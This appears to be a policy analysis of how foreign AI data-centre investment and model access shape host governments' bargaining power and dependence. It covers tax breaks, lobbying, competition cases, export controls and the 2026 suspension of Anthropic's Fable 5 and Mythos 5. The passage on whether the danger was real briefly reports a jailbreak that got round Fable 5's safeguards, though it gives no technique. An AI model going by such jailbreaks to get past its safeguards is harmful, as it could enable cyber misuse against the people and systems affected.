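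National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) disputes that the exemptions are a cost. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, so data centres are getting ordinary treatment. The principle is reasonable, because a tax on equipment tends to reach customers through higher prices. But it does not settle whether a state gets enough benefit to justify the lost revenue. Virginia created its exemption to attract data centres, and companies told JLARC that it was an important factor in where they built. If Georgia's 70% figure is about right, however, the exemption was not the decisive factor for most of them.

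### Does the host gain power once the data centre is built?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described how a host country's bargaining position can improve after a company invests. Before a company opens a mine, it can walk away, so the government has to offer generous terms. Once the company has spent its money on shafts and railways that it cannot move, the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the profits or even take over the mine. Vernon called the original agreement an "obsolescing bargain" because its terms become outdated as soon as the investment is made.

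An AI data centre wears out much faster than a mine, so a government that offers generous terms now cannot count on recovering the money later. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, of which $800 million pays for chips and other IT equipment that lasts five years. By the end of the third year, the equipment has lost about $480 million of its value. If the government then raises taxes sharply, the company can run the existing equipment for two more years and send the next generation of chips to another country, leaving the government with a building and a power supply. The government's power over the company is greatest just after new chips arrive and declines as they age. Every few years, when the company has to decide whether to replace the chips, the two sides return to something like their first negotiation.

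The host still has some advantage, because a company cannot take its grid connection or planning permission elsewhere. Both have become so hard to obtain that a company with a working site has good reason to stay. JLARC found that companies consider costs over 15 to 20 years when choosing a location, which means they expect to install several generations of equipment there.

Virginia offers a partial test of Vernon's theory. About 13% of the world's data centre capacity was already in the north of the state when JLARC reported, so the theory would predict tougher terms for these companies. Virginia's sales-tax exemption expires in 2035, and industry representatives unanimously told JLARC that this would make it harder for the state to keep existing data centres as well as attract new ones. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because companies would pay tax on every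 replacement server without the exemption. The legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget because it could not agree on the exemption.

Elsewhere governments have started to bargain harder, but mostly with new investors, whereas in Vernon's account the established investors lose their privileges. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that Ohio and other states were considering ending exemptions for future sites, and Ohio's governor has since imposed a moratorium. Oregon paused its subsidies for further study and Alabama tightened its time limits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of such tax breaks. The change seems to come more from public anger and tight budgets than from governments realising that data centres cannot leave.

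Some governments are giving up the chance to renegotiate. India's proposed tax holiday would last 21 years, long enough for at least three generations of chips. This reassures investors who fear the treatment Vernon described. Britain has been more cautious with its electricity discounts, which it will review in 2030.

### Structural power

A government may also change its policies when no company has asked for anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, businesses decide how much to invest, and their decisions determine whether people have jobs and whether tax revenue grows. Voters blame the government when these things go badly. But the government can only encourage companies to invest, not order them to, so ministers learn to consider in advance how a policy will affect investment. Political scientists use the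 term "structural power" for the influence a company has, even without lobbying, because governments need its investment.

Lindblom did not assume that anyone was conspiring. An investor that cancels a project because of a new tax may only be trying to control its costs. But the cancellation has the same effect on policy as a threat, because ministers who remember it will hesitate to introduce another tax.

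The British paper on AI Growth Zones largely fits Lindblom's expectations. It states that the government cannot achieve its ambitions unless "we peel back regulatory frictions and create a sufficiently attractive investment environment". It describes its planning reforms as a minimum and invites investors to help work out what else may be necessary. The government has also urged the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" (quoted in Kirkwood).

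But these documents do not prove that structural power was at work. British grid connections are slow, as the companies that planned to use Loughton discovered, and a government planning to build its own data centres would also want to speed them up. Clearer evidence would be a minister who favoured a rule but dropped it before anyone objected, for fear of losing a project. Historians may find such cases when the internal papers become public.

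Structural power should also vary with circumstances. It is strongest when a country badly needs the investment and the company can easily go elsewhere. Japan accounts for so little of Microsoft's spending that the company's departure would be harder on Japanese ministers, who would have to explain it, than on the company. A government with spare electricity, its own capital or several rival investors has less to fear.

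### Lobbying and advice

Direct influence is easier to observe because meetings, appointments and donations leave records. In October 2024, the same month as Microsoft's five-year software agreement, the British government made Clare Barclay, the chief executive of Microsoft UK, chair of the council that advises it on industrial strategy. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met people representing or close to Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, according to a *Guardian* analysis that Kirkwood cites.

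Outside expertise may shape policy more than the meetings do. Few officials know how to plan a large computing site or estimate what AI could do for a health service, so governments ask people who do, many of whom have a financial interest in the answer. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the UK government adopted all 50 of his recommendations. He had declared investments in many technology companies, and he gave up his stake in one, Faculty AI, after criticism.

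Think tanks provide another channel for influencing policy. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change has argued for wider use of AI in public services and looser copyright rules on training data. Its funders include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software and cloud company Oracle. US filings show that Ellison's foundation gave the institute more than £52 million in 2023 and promised another $218 million. The institute says it keeps its editorial independence. It told a conference that AI could save the government up to £40 billion a year. Journalists later traced that figure to OpenAI's GPT-4 model rather than original research.

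This evidence shows that companies had access to the government and that some of its advisers had conflicts of interest, but not that either changed policy. On copyright, for example, AI developers had not got what they wanted by April 2026, when OpenAI cited the unsettled rules as one reason for pausing Stargate UK.

### Pressure through trade deals

The investor's home government can ask for things that a company might hesitate to demand. The best-documented case is the United States' dispute with Britain over Britain's digital services tax. The 2% tax on large technology companies such as Google, Amazon and Apple raises about £800 million a year.

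The £31 billion of investment that companies announced in September 2025 accompanied the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between the British and American governments. It covered joint research, exports of AI equipment and cooperation on standards. It was a memorandum of understanding, so neither side had a legal duty to carry it out. IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* points out that the deal also depended on "substantive progress" in a wider trade agreement. The United States could therefore hold up cooperation on AI over an unrelated trade dispute.

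The United States paused the technology deal within three months, British officials confirmed in December 2025. According to ThePrint, American negotiators were unhappy about Britain's digital tax, online safety rules and restrictions on food imports. The chancellor had just confirmed that the tax would stay. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reports that one British official described the pause to the *Financial Times* as "hardball negotiating" and said Britain would stand its ground. Ministers also insisted that they would not trade away digital regulation or the tax.

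Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, reports that President Trump increased the pressure in June 2026 by threatening 100% tariffs on imports from any country with a digital services tax. The European Union, which had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before, did not give way. But by August, Britain had indicated that it might reconsider its tax, according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. The dispute was still unresolved in late October, and Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes the technology deal as only partly revived, with no agreement on the tax or online safety.

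Britain kept its tax when the United States suspended the technology deal, and softened its position only after the tariff threat. This suggests that ministers feared losing exports more than losing help with AI. However, this is a single case, and the tariff threat may not fully explain the change, because Britain also changed prime minister during 2026. AI investment still looks like one of several sources of leverage in this dispute, and probably not the strongest.

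American companies and their government do not always want the same thing. In November 2026, Trump threatened to penalise companies that build data centres abroad, targeting the same investments his government had celebrated in Britain a year earlier. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report from a left-wing British think tank, calls the two "frenemies" because they sometimes strengthen and sometimes undermine each other. A host country may therefore face pressure from Washington that the investor does not want.

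### How could anyone tell influence from agreement?

If a company asks for faster planning decisions and the government speeds them up, the company may have persuaded the government, or the government may have wanted faster decisions already. To show influence, a researcher needs evidence of what the government would have done without the request. The strongest evidence would be a case in which ministers opposed a policy, a large investor asked for it, and the ministers changed their minds although nothing else had changed. A comparison with a similar country that did not receive the investment and did not change its policy would also help.

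Research on corporate influence over AI policy rarely meets this standard. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews suggest how influence might work, but they record the beliefs of a small group and cover only the United States, the companies' home country.

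The *Guardian*'s count of Peter Kyle's meetings is useful because it compares him with the previous minister. But it measures contact rather than influence, and Kyle may have sought the meetings himself. A minister whose job was to attract investment would be expected to meet investors often.

Common Wealth uses a third method, comparing what companies said with what governments later did. It notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission that advised the US government on AI and national security from 2018, and that executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon sat on it. It also notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt mainly with harmful uses and did not make companies disclose their training data, an approach close to what Microsoft's chief executive had recommended. These parallels are striking, but a study that looks for similarities will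 show companies getting the policies they wanted more often than one that also records their defeats.

Slattery's research on subsidies points to a better approach, which is to use a comparison group. In a separate working paper, she found that American states with a governor facing re-election were willing to pay more for a factory than states without one. This suggests that part of what looks like corporate power is a politician's wish to announce jobs before an election.

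#### The view that governments share the companies' aims

On this view, companies have little influence on policy. Governments want economic growth, better public services and military strength, and many ministers believe that AI will bring all three. The British government says that data centres in Britain are essential for protecting sensitive data and withstanding global shocks. It lacks the money to build many of them itself, as Verdict notes, after decades of underinvestment in transport, health and defence. Ministers in that position would seek Microsoft's investment even if the company never lobbied them.

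This explains why governments with very different politics have made similar offers, and why ministers enthusiastically promoted investments that later stalled.

Lindblom argued that businesses help form the opinions of voters and politicians, so governments end up sharing aims that business taught them to hold. The Tony Blair Institute's funding gives some reason to take this seriously. But if taken too far, the argument becomes impossible to disprove, because both resistance and agreement count as signs of corporate power. Policies where the interests of the state and the investor clearly differ, such as tax and competition, are more informative.

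#### The British competition case

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, a legal label for companies with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The status would let the CMA impose rules, known as conduct requirements, on how Microsoft treats its customers and competitors. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office software, security software, and databases. *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the CMA will investigate whether customers can freely choose AI tools that compete with Copilot.

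The CMA made its proposal about Microsoft thirteen months after the company made the largest pledge in the £31 billion package. The proposal is good evidence that a British regulator can act against the country's biggest AI investor despite the size of its pledge.

The CMA's treatment of cloud services weakens the point. In July 2025 an independent group of CMA panel members completed an inquiry into the cloud market, which is much closer to the AI investments than office software is. The inquiry found that Microsoft and Amazon each had up to 40% of the British market and that customers very rarely switched. It recommended that the CMA investigate whether to designate both companies as having strategic market status. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to prioritise that investigation. Microsoft and Amazon had instead offered voluntary changes, such as lower charges for moving data out of their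 clouds.

In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), the law firm Macfarlanes saw advantages in a quick, informal solution but noted that the companies' promises were not legally enforceable. It suggested that the CMA may have been cautious because ministers were pressing it to regulate less for the sake of growth, or because the unit responsible had about 60 people instead of the 200 it had planned. The public record does not show which reason mattered more.

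The CMA is also still examining the cloud market. Its business software case covers one of the inquiry's main complaints, that Microsoft charges rival cloud companies more for its software than it charges its own cloud customers. In October the CMA also said that Microsoft and Amazon could do more to give customers a choice. It began collecting further evidence from cloud developers on 19 November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

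The delayed grid connection explains Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton much better than retaliation for the CMA's proposal does. A reader who knew only the dates might still suspect retaliation, because news of the withdrawal appeared two days after the proposal.

For now, the proposal places no new duties on Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), the regulator must make its final decision by 13 February 2027. If it confirms the designation, it must then decide which conduct requirements to impose. Ministers still hoping for Microsoft's £22 billion will have an interest in how strict those requirements are.

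## What dependence does it create, and what happens when access is cut off?

Britain's competition regulator can set rules for how Microsoft treats British customers, but it can do little if the US government orders an American company to withdraw a service from them. The harm would depend on how much Britain relied on the service and how quickly it could replace it.

### Hirschman's account

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of reliance in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which tried to explain how Nazi Germany had gained influence over its smaller neighbours through ordinary trade. In 1938 Germany supplied more than half of Bulgaria's imports and bought more than half of its exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Ending that trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but barely affected Germany.

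Hirschman concluded that a country gains power over a trading partner when stopping the trade would hurt it less than it would hurt the partner. The country does not have to threaten its partner, because both governments can see who would suffer more. Trade also creates groups in the dependent country that profit from it and want their government to stay on good terms with the supplier.

The buyer's loss depends on the supplier's share of the supply, the harm done while that share is missing, and the time needed to replace it. Suppose AI services are worth $10 billion a year to a country, and companies from one foreign state provide 70% of them. If those companies cut off access, the country at first loses $7 billion a year. If it builds up substitutes steadily over two years, on average half of the lost supply is missing during that time, so the total loss is $7 billion. If the cutoff costs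 the suppliers $2 billion in profit, they lose much less than the country does.

If the country could replace the services in three months, it would lose less than $0.9 billion, and the suppliers would have more to lose from a cutoff than the country. Reducing the foreign share from 70% to 50% would help much less, because the country would still lose $5 billion if replacement took two years.

### Dependence layer by layer

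The table gives these quantities for a middle-sized European country that makes no advanced chips or frontier models and hosts several American-owned data centres. The replacement times are rough estimates, except those for data centres, which follow the construction times given by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Layer | Foreign share | If the supply stops | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
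| Energy | Depends on imported fuel | Data centres close when backup power runs out | Years for new power plants |
| Chips | Nearly all | Installed chips keep working, but growth stops | A decade or more for a domestic industry |
| Data centres | On home soil, often foreign-owned | The owner can shut down its services | Two to three and a half years |
| Cloud software | About 70% American | Services and security updates stop | Months to years |
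| Frontier models | Nearly all | The model stops at once | Days to switch to another model, years to train one |
| Applications | Mixed | Programs that need the missing cloud or model fail | Weeks to months |

Building data centres in the country reduces only one of the dependencies in the table. The chips still come from abroad and need regular replacement, so the effects of an embargo would build slowly and then become severe.

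Cloud software is a more immediate problem. Customers sign in through systems that the cloud company runs, and its engineers send out the updates. A government that seized the data center would have the servers, but not the source code or the people who maintain it.

Closed models create a similar dependence, because a developer can let a cloud company run its model in a local data centre and still decide who may use it.

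### How researchers measure it

Most published figures describe shares. More than 80% of the technology the European Union uses comes from outside it, according to EU figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Another common figure is that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) bases this figure on the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security published in April 2026.

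In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu separate three kinds of control: whether AI data centres are on a country's territory, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country that hosts many Microsoft data centres has more control through territory than through ownership or chips.

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 assesses individual suppliers instead of countries. It scores them on eight objectives, including whether Europeans could run the service without foreign help, and gives the most weight to the supply chain.

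None of these measures estimates how long a country would need to replace a supplier, which mattered more in the example above than the supplier's share. Real interruptions are better evidence, though few have lasted long enough to show how a whole country would cope.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman mostly compared pairs of countries. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied networks such as those for international payments and internet traffic. These networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use that hub against others. Farrell and Newman called this "weaponized interdependence".

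A state that controls a network's hub can block others from using it (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions and American pressure, and the US Treasury obtained its records after 2001 to trace terrorist financing. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the same pattern, with a handful of products and the clouds that serve them as the hub.

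The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, is an example of the panopticon effect. It requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or similar order, wherever they store it. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether an American warrant could reach emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

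Under the Act, investigators still need a legal order in a particular case, which the company can challenge. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that also let their own police request data directly from American companies. The Act doesn't give anyone the power to switch off a service. That power comes mainly from export controls and sanctions.

### Export controls on chips

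The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to many other countries because it feared the chips might reach China or other adversaries through them.

Kazakhstan's government ordered a national supercomputer built on Nvidia chips, but the wait for American permission delayed it. The machine, called Alem.cloud, started in July 2025. The delay happened even though the two governments were on good terms and the United States was not trying to punish Kazakhstan.

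In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, while countries under arms embargoes would have had almost none. All other countries, including EU members such as Poland, would have faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the plan in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

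A country denied new chips can keep using those it has, but users of a closed model lose it as soon as access is cut off, as happened to customers around the world in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released a preview of a model called Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic limited access to organisations that would use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Roughly 200 organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

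On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse, went on general sale.

#### What the government ordered

Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before sending either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

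Reuters, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in Dawn, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

Anthropic disabled both models for everybody that night, though Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order applied at once and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that all its other models remained available.

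#### Who lost access

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the models into their operations and had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual right to compensation.

The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few hospitals can have come to rely on it so quickly, and they could go back to Anthropic's older models or use a competitor's. Losing every Anthropic model, or one that customers had used for a year, would have been much harder to cope with.

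Customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost access, even where those companies had local data centres.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is less clear. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they still had the older preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The same article, citing Bloomberg, lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those that lost access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer of access that the EU received in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost within days, so it is uncertain how much European officials had been able to use the model. Even parts of the US National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire.

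#### How it ended

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting Commerce Department officials in person on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The organisations approved at this stage were all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

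The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after Anthropic had switched it off. Approved American organisations had regained Mythos 5 after about two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could have it.

Both sides made concessions to reach this outcome. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter to block the technique that had worried the government. The filter stops it in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to work on government priorities, and computing power for government testing. Foreign customers therefore regained access to a more restricted product, on terms their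 own governments had not helped negotiate.

#### Was the danger real?

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the competing accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

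When Anthropic later tested this, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, while the government has published no evidence. The *New York Times* reported that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. The Pentagon had also already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models. This makes the government's account harder to accept without evidence, though it does not prove that the order was retaliation.

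#### Was it legal?

Export controls normally apply when a company sends something abroad, but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers while the model stays on the servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) therefore calls the order novel both for treating a model as a controlled item and for treating access to it as an export.

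The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the department lacked this power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls within weeks, which left the legal question open. A later administration could try the same thing, and a foreign customer would have to comply long before a court ruled.

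#### Was it aimed at Europe?

Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington could use against them. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", in Nolan's summary. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making access cut-offs normal.

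Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees. He points out that the government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, Americans included. No law clearly allowed officials to order this, so they used export controls, which were available immediately but distinguish between Americans and foreigners. On this reading, Europeans were affected by a badly chosen legal tool in a dispute between Washington and one company.

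This account explains 12 June convincingly but fits 26 June less well, because by then officials could choose whom to readmit, and they started with Americans. Whatever the motive, a European hospital or bank would lose the same service for the same time, and Christakis accepts that the dependence is real.

The US government can also limit access without a formal order. In late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Because the company had agreed to limit the release, foreign customers had no licensing decision to challenge.

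### Sanctions

Microsoft was involved in two earlier cases that arose from sanctions, one American and one European.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions prohibit American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

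Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the International Criminal Court (ICC), and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, its chief prosecutor. This leaves unclear who disconnected him and whether the court could have refused. Khan's colleagues kept their email, so accounts in which Microsoft shut down the ICC are wrong. But an international court based in the Netherlands still lost a service for its chief prosecutor because of a decision in Washington. The court has since decided to replace its Microsoft office software.

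The second case concerned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds about 49%. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. On 22 July Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Nayara had paid for them and neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

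Nayara argued that European sanctions had no force in India. Microsoft has a large European business and may have feared penalties there. Nobody has shown that a European authority ordered it to act in India, so the suspension seems to have resulted from the company's own cautious reading of the law. A country that studied only American law would have missed this risk.

Nayara's email was fairly easy to replace. If the company had run its refinery's control systems on Microsoft's cloud, eight days without service could have affected fuel supplies.

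### When the company decides

A company may also withdraw a service for its own reasons. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, without any government ordering it to. The *Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first report. A well-funded military with technical staff can apparently change suppliers quickly, at least for stored data.

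Microsoft's decision, which many people will approve of, shows that a private company can withdraw its services from a state if it objects to how the state uses them. A government planning to run defence or police systems on a foreign cloud has to take this into account.

Britain had a milder case in September 2026. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give the institute access to its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, although similar American organisations got access. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute.

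It is unclear how freely Anthropic made this choice. Three months earlier it had needed American permission to give Mythos 5 to any foreigner, and it had since promised to work more closely with US officials. Some observers see growing protectionism among American developers. The institute relied on cooperation that Anthropic could legally end, so Britain had little to bargain with.

Ordinary business decisions can have similar effects. A developer may retire an old model or raise its price, and a cloud company may decide against new data centres in a country, as Microsoft did when it left Loughton. These decisions usually come with more notice than Anthropic's customers had on 12 June, but they are much more common than government orders.

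### Lock-in

A customer can become dependent even if nobody interrupts the service. Suppose a ministry pays its cloud company £10 million a year, and a competitor offers an equally good service for £8 million. Moving would cost a one-off £6 million, because the ministry would have to copy its data, rewrite programs that use the first company's tools, retrain staff and run both systems for a while. If the ministry plans three years ahead, the £6 million it would save only covers the cost of moving, so it has no financial reason to move.

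The cloud company can therefore charge an extra £2 million a year without losing the customer. In general, the most it can add each year is the switching cost divided by the number of years the customer plans ahead. If the ministry builds more programs on the same tools and its switching cost rises to £12 million, the possible surcharge doubles to £4 million a year, even if each new program was a sensible purchase by itself.

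The British cloud inquiry found that customers very rarely switch, which is consistent with this, though satisfied customers also stay. Discounts may hide the problem for years. A five-year agreement on favourable terms, such as the one between Microsoft and the British government, saves money now, but if public bodies build more on Microsoft's products during it, they will be in a weaker bargaining position when it ends.

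AI models create less lock-in than cloud services. A program that sends questions to one model can usually send them to another after some adjustment and testing, so customers could replace Fable 5 in days if they accepted a less capable model. They can't do this when no other model can do the task, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 had no equal for cybersecurity work.

Lock-in also makes the other dangers worse, because it lengthens the time a country needs to replace a supplier. If the ministry needs two years to leave its cloud company, it will be in trouble for two years when the company suddenly withdraws.

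### Does the company depend on the host too?

Defenders of foreign investment reply that the investor also depends on the host country. Microsoft is spending about $10 billion on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and cannot move the buildings. If it cut off Emirati customers, it would lose their payments, and the government could seize its property. On Hirschman's account, assets like these should reduce a company's power over the host country by making the company less willing to cut off access.

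The Nayara case gives this some support. Microsoft has a large business in India, and its Indian subsidiary has to obey Indian courts. Microsoft restored the services two days after Nayara sued, before the court had ruled. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, but Microsoft clearly had something to lose. At Loughton, by contrast, it had planned to rent space from Nscale and had no data centre of its own to abandon.

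The argument is much weaker when the company's own government orders the cutoff. If Washington had ordered Microsoft to suspend services in the Emirates, the company would have had to weigh its property there against criminal penalties at home and the loss of its far larger American business. Most companies would obey. The host could take over the data centre in response, but would have to run it without Microsoft's software updates or new American chips.

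Model developers have even less at stake abroad, because they can serve foreign customers from data centres that other companies own. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, though it called the order disproportionate and negotiated hard to have it lifted, because it was losing customers everywhere, including at home.

Governments also depend to some extent on foreign customers. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, urged the government to lift the restrictions. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight. There is no public evidence that foreign protests shortened the ban, and American companies had at least as much reason to want it to end.

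Over time, a supplier that interrupts service may lose its customers for good. An opinion article published by CEPA, an American think tank, argued that the ban had already pushed European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this was enough to make even allies pay for alternatives. Europe built its own system, Galileo, but it did not offer its first services until December 2016.

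## Do "sovereign AI" products sold by the same companies reduce the dependence?

Few governments can afford to build an alternative to American AI, as Europe did to GPS with Galileo. American companies now offer them the same chips, clouds and models with more local control, which is quicker than building their own, and sell these products as "sovereign AI". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did the most to popularise the term after he told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed its own sovereign AI. These sales reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

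The broadest survey of this market is *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It uses company announcements and press reports to identify products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI explicitly present as sovereign. It includes an Nvidia project only if Nvidia or its partner called it an "AI factory", and an OpenAI project only if it belonged to a named programme such as OpenAI for Countries. As of June 2026, it lists Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives. About half of the OpenAI initiatives involve Stargate data centres, and six deal only with education.

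These rules keep the counts consistent but make them depend on the companies' marketing. A national computing centre full of Nvidia chips doesn't count unless somebody has called it an AI factory. An announcement can also count before anything is running, and OpenAI had already shelved Stargate UK when the survey came out. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. Still, the researchers conclude that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence", which these funders probably didn't want to hear.

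### Who runs a sovereign cloud?

Meinhardt and colleagues sort sovereign clouds by who operates them. The hyperscaler may run the cloud itself and add technical controls, or a local company may run it with the hyperscaler's software. For the most sensitive work, a customer can buy a version with no connection to the outside network. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has its own column in the table below because AWS owns it but has separated it from the rest of its business.

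| | Run by the hyperscaler | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Run by a local partner | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | – | S3NS (Google technology) | Google Cloud Air-Gapped |
| Encryption keys | Customer can keep them outside the cloud | Customer, AWS or a specialist company | Customer or S3NS | Kept on site |
| Administrators | Microsoft's staff | Staff of AWS's German subsidiary, living in the EU | S3NS's staff in France | Customer, local partner or Google |
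| Courts | Local and American | European, and American through the owner | French and European | Local, though American law binds the supplier |
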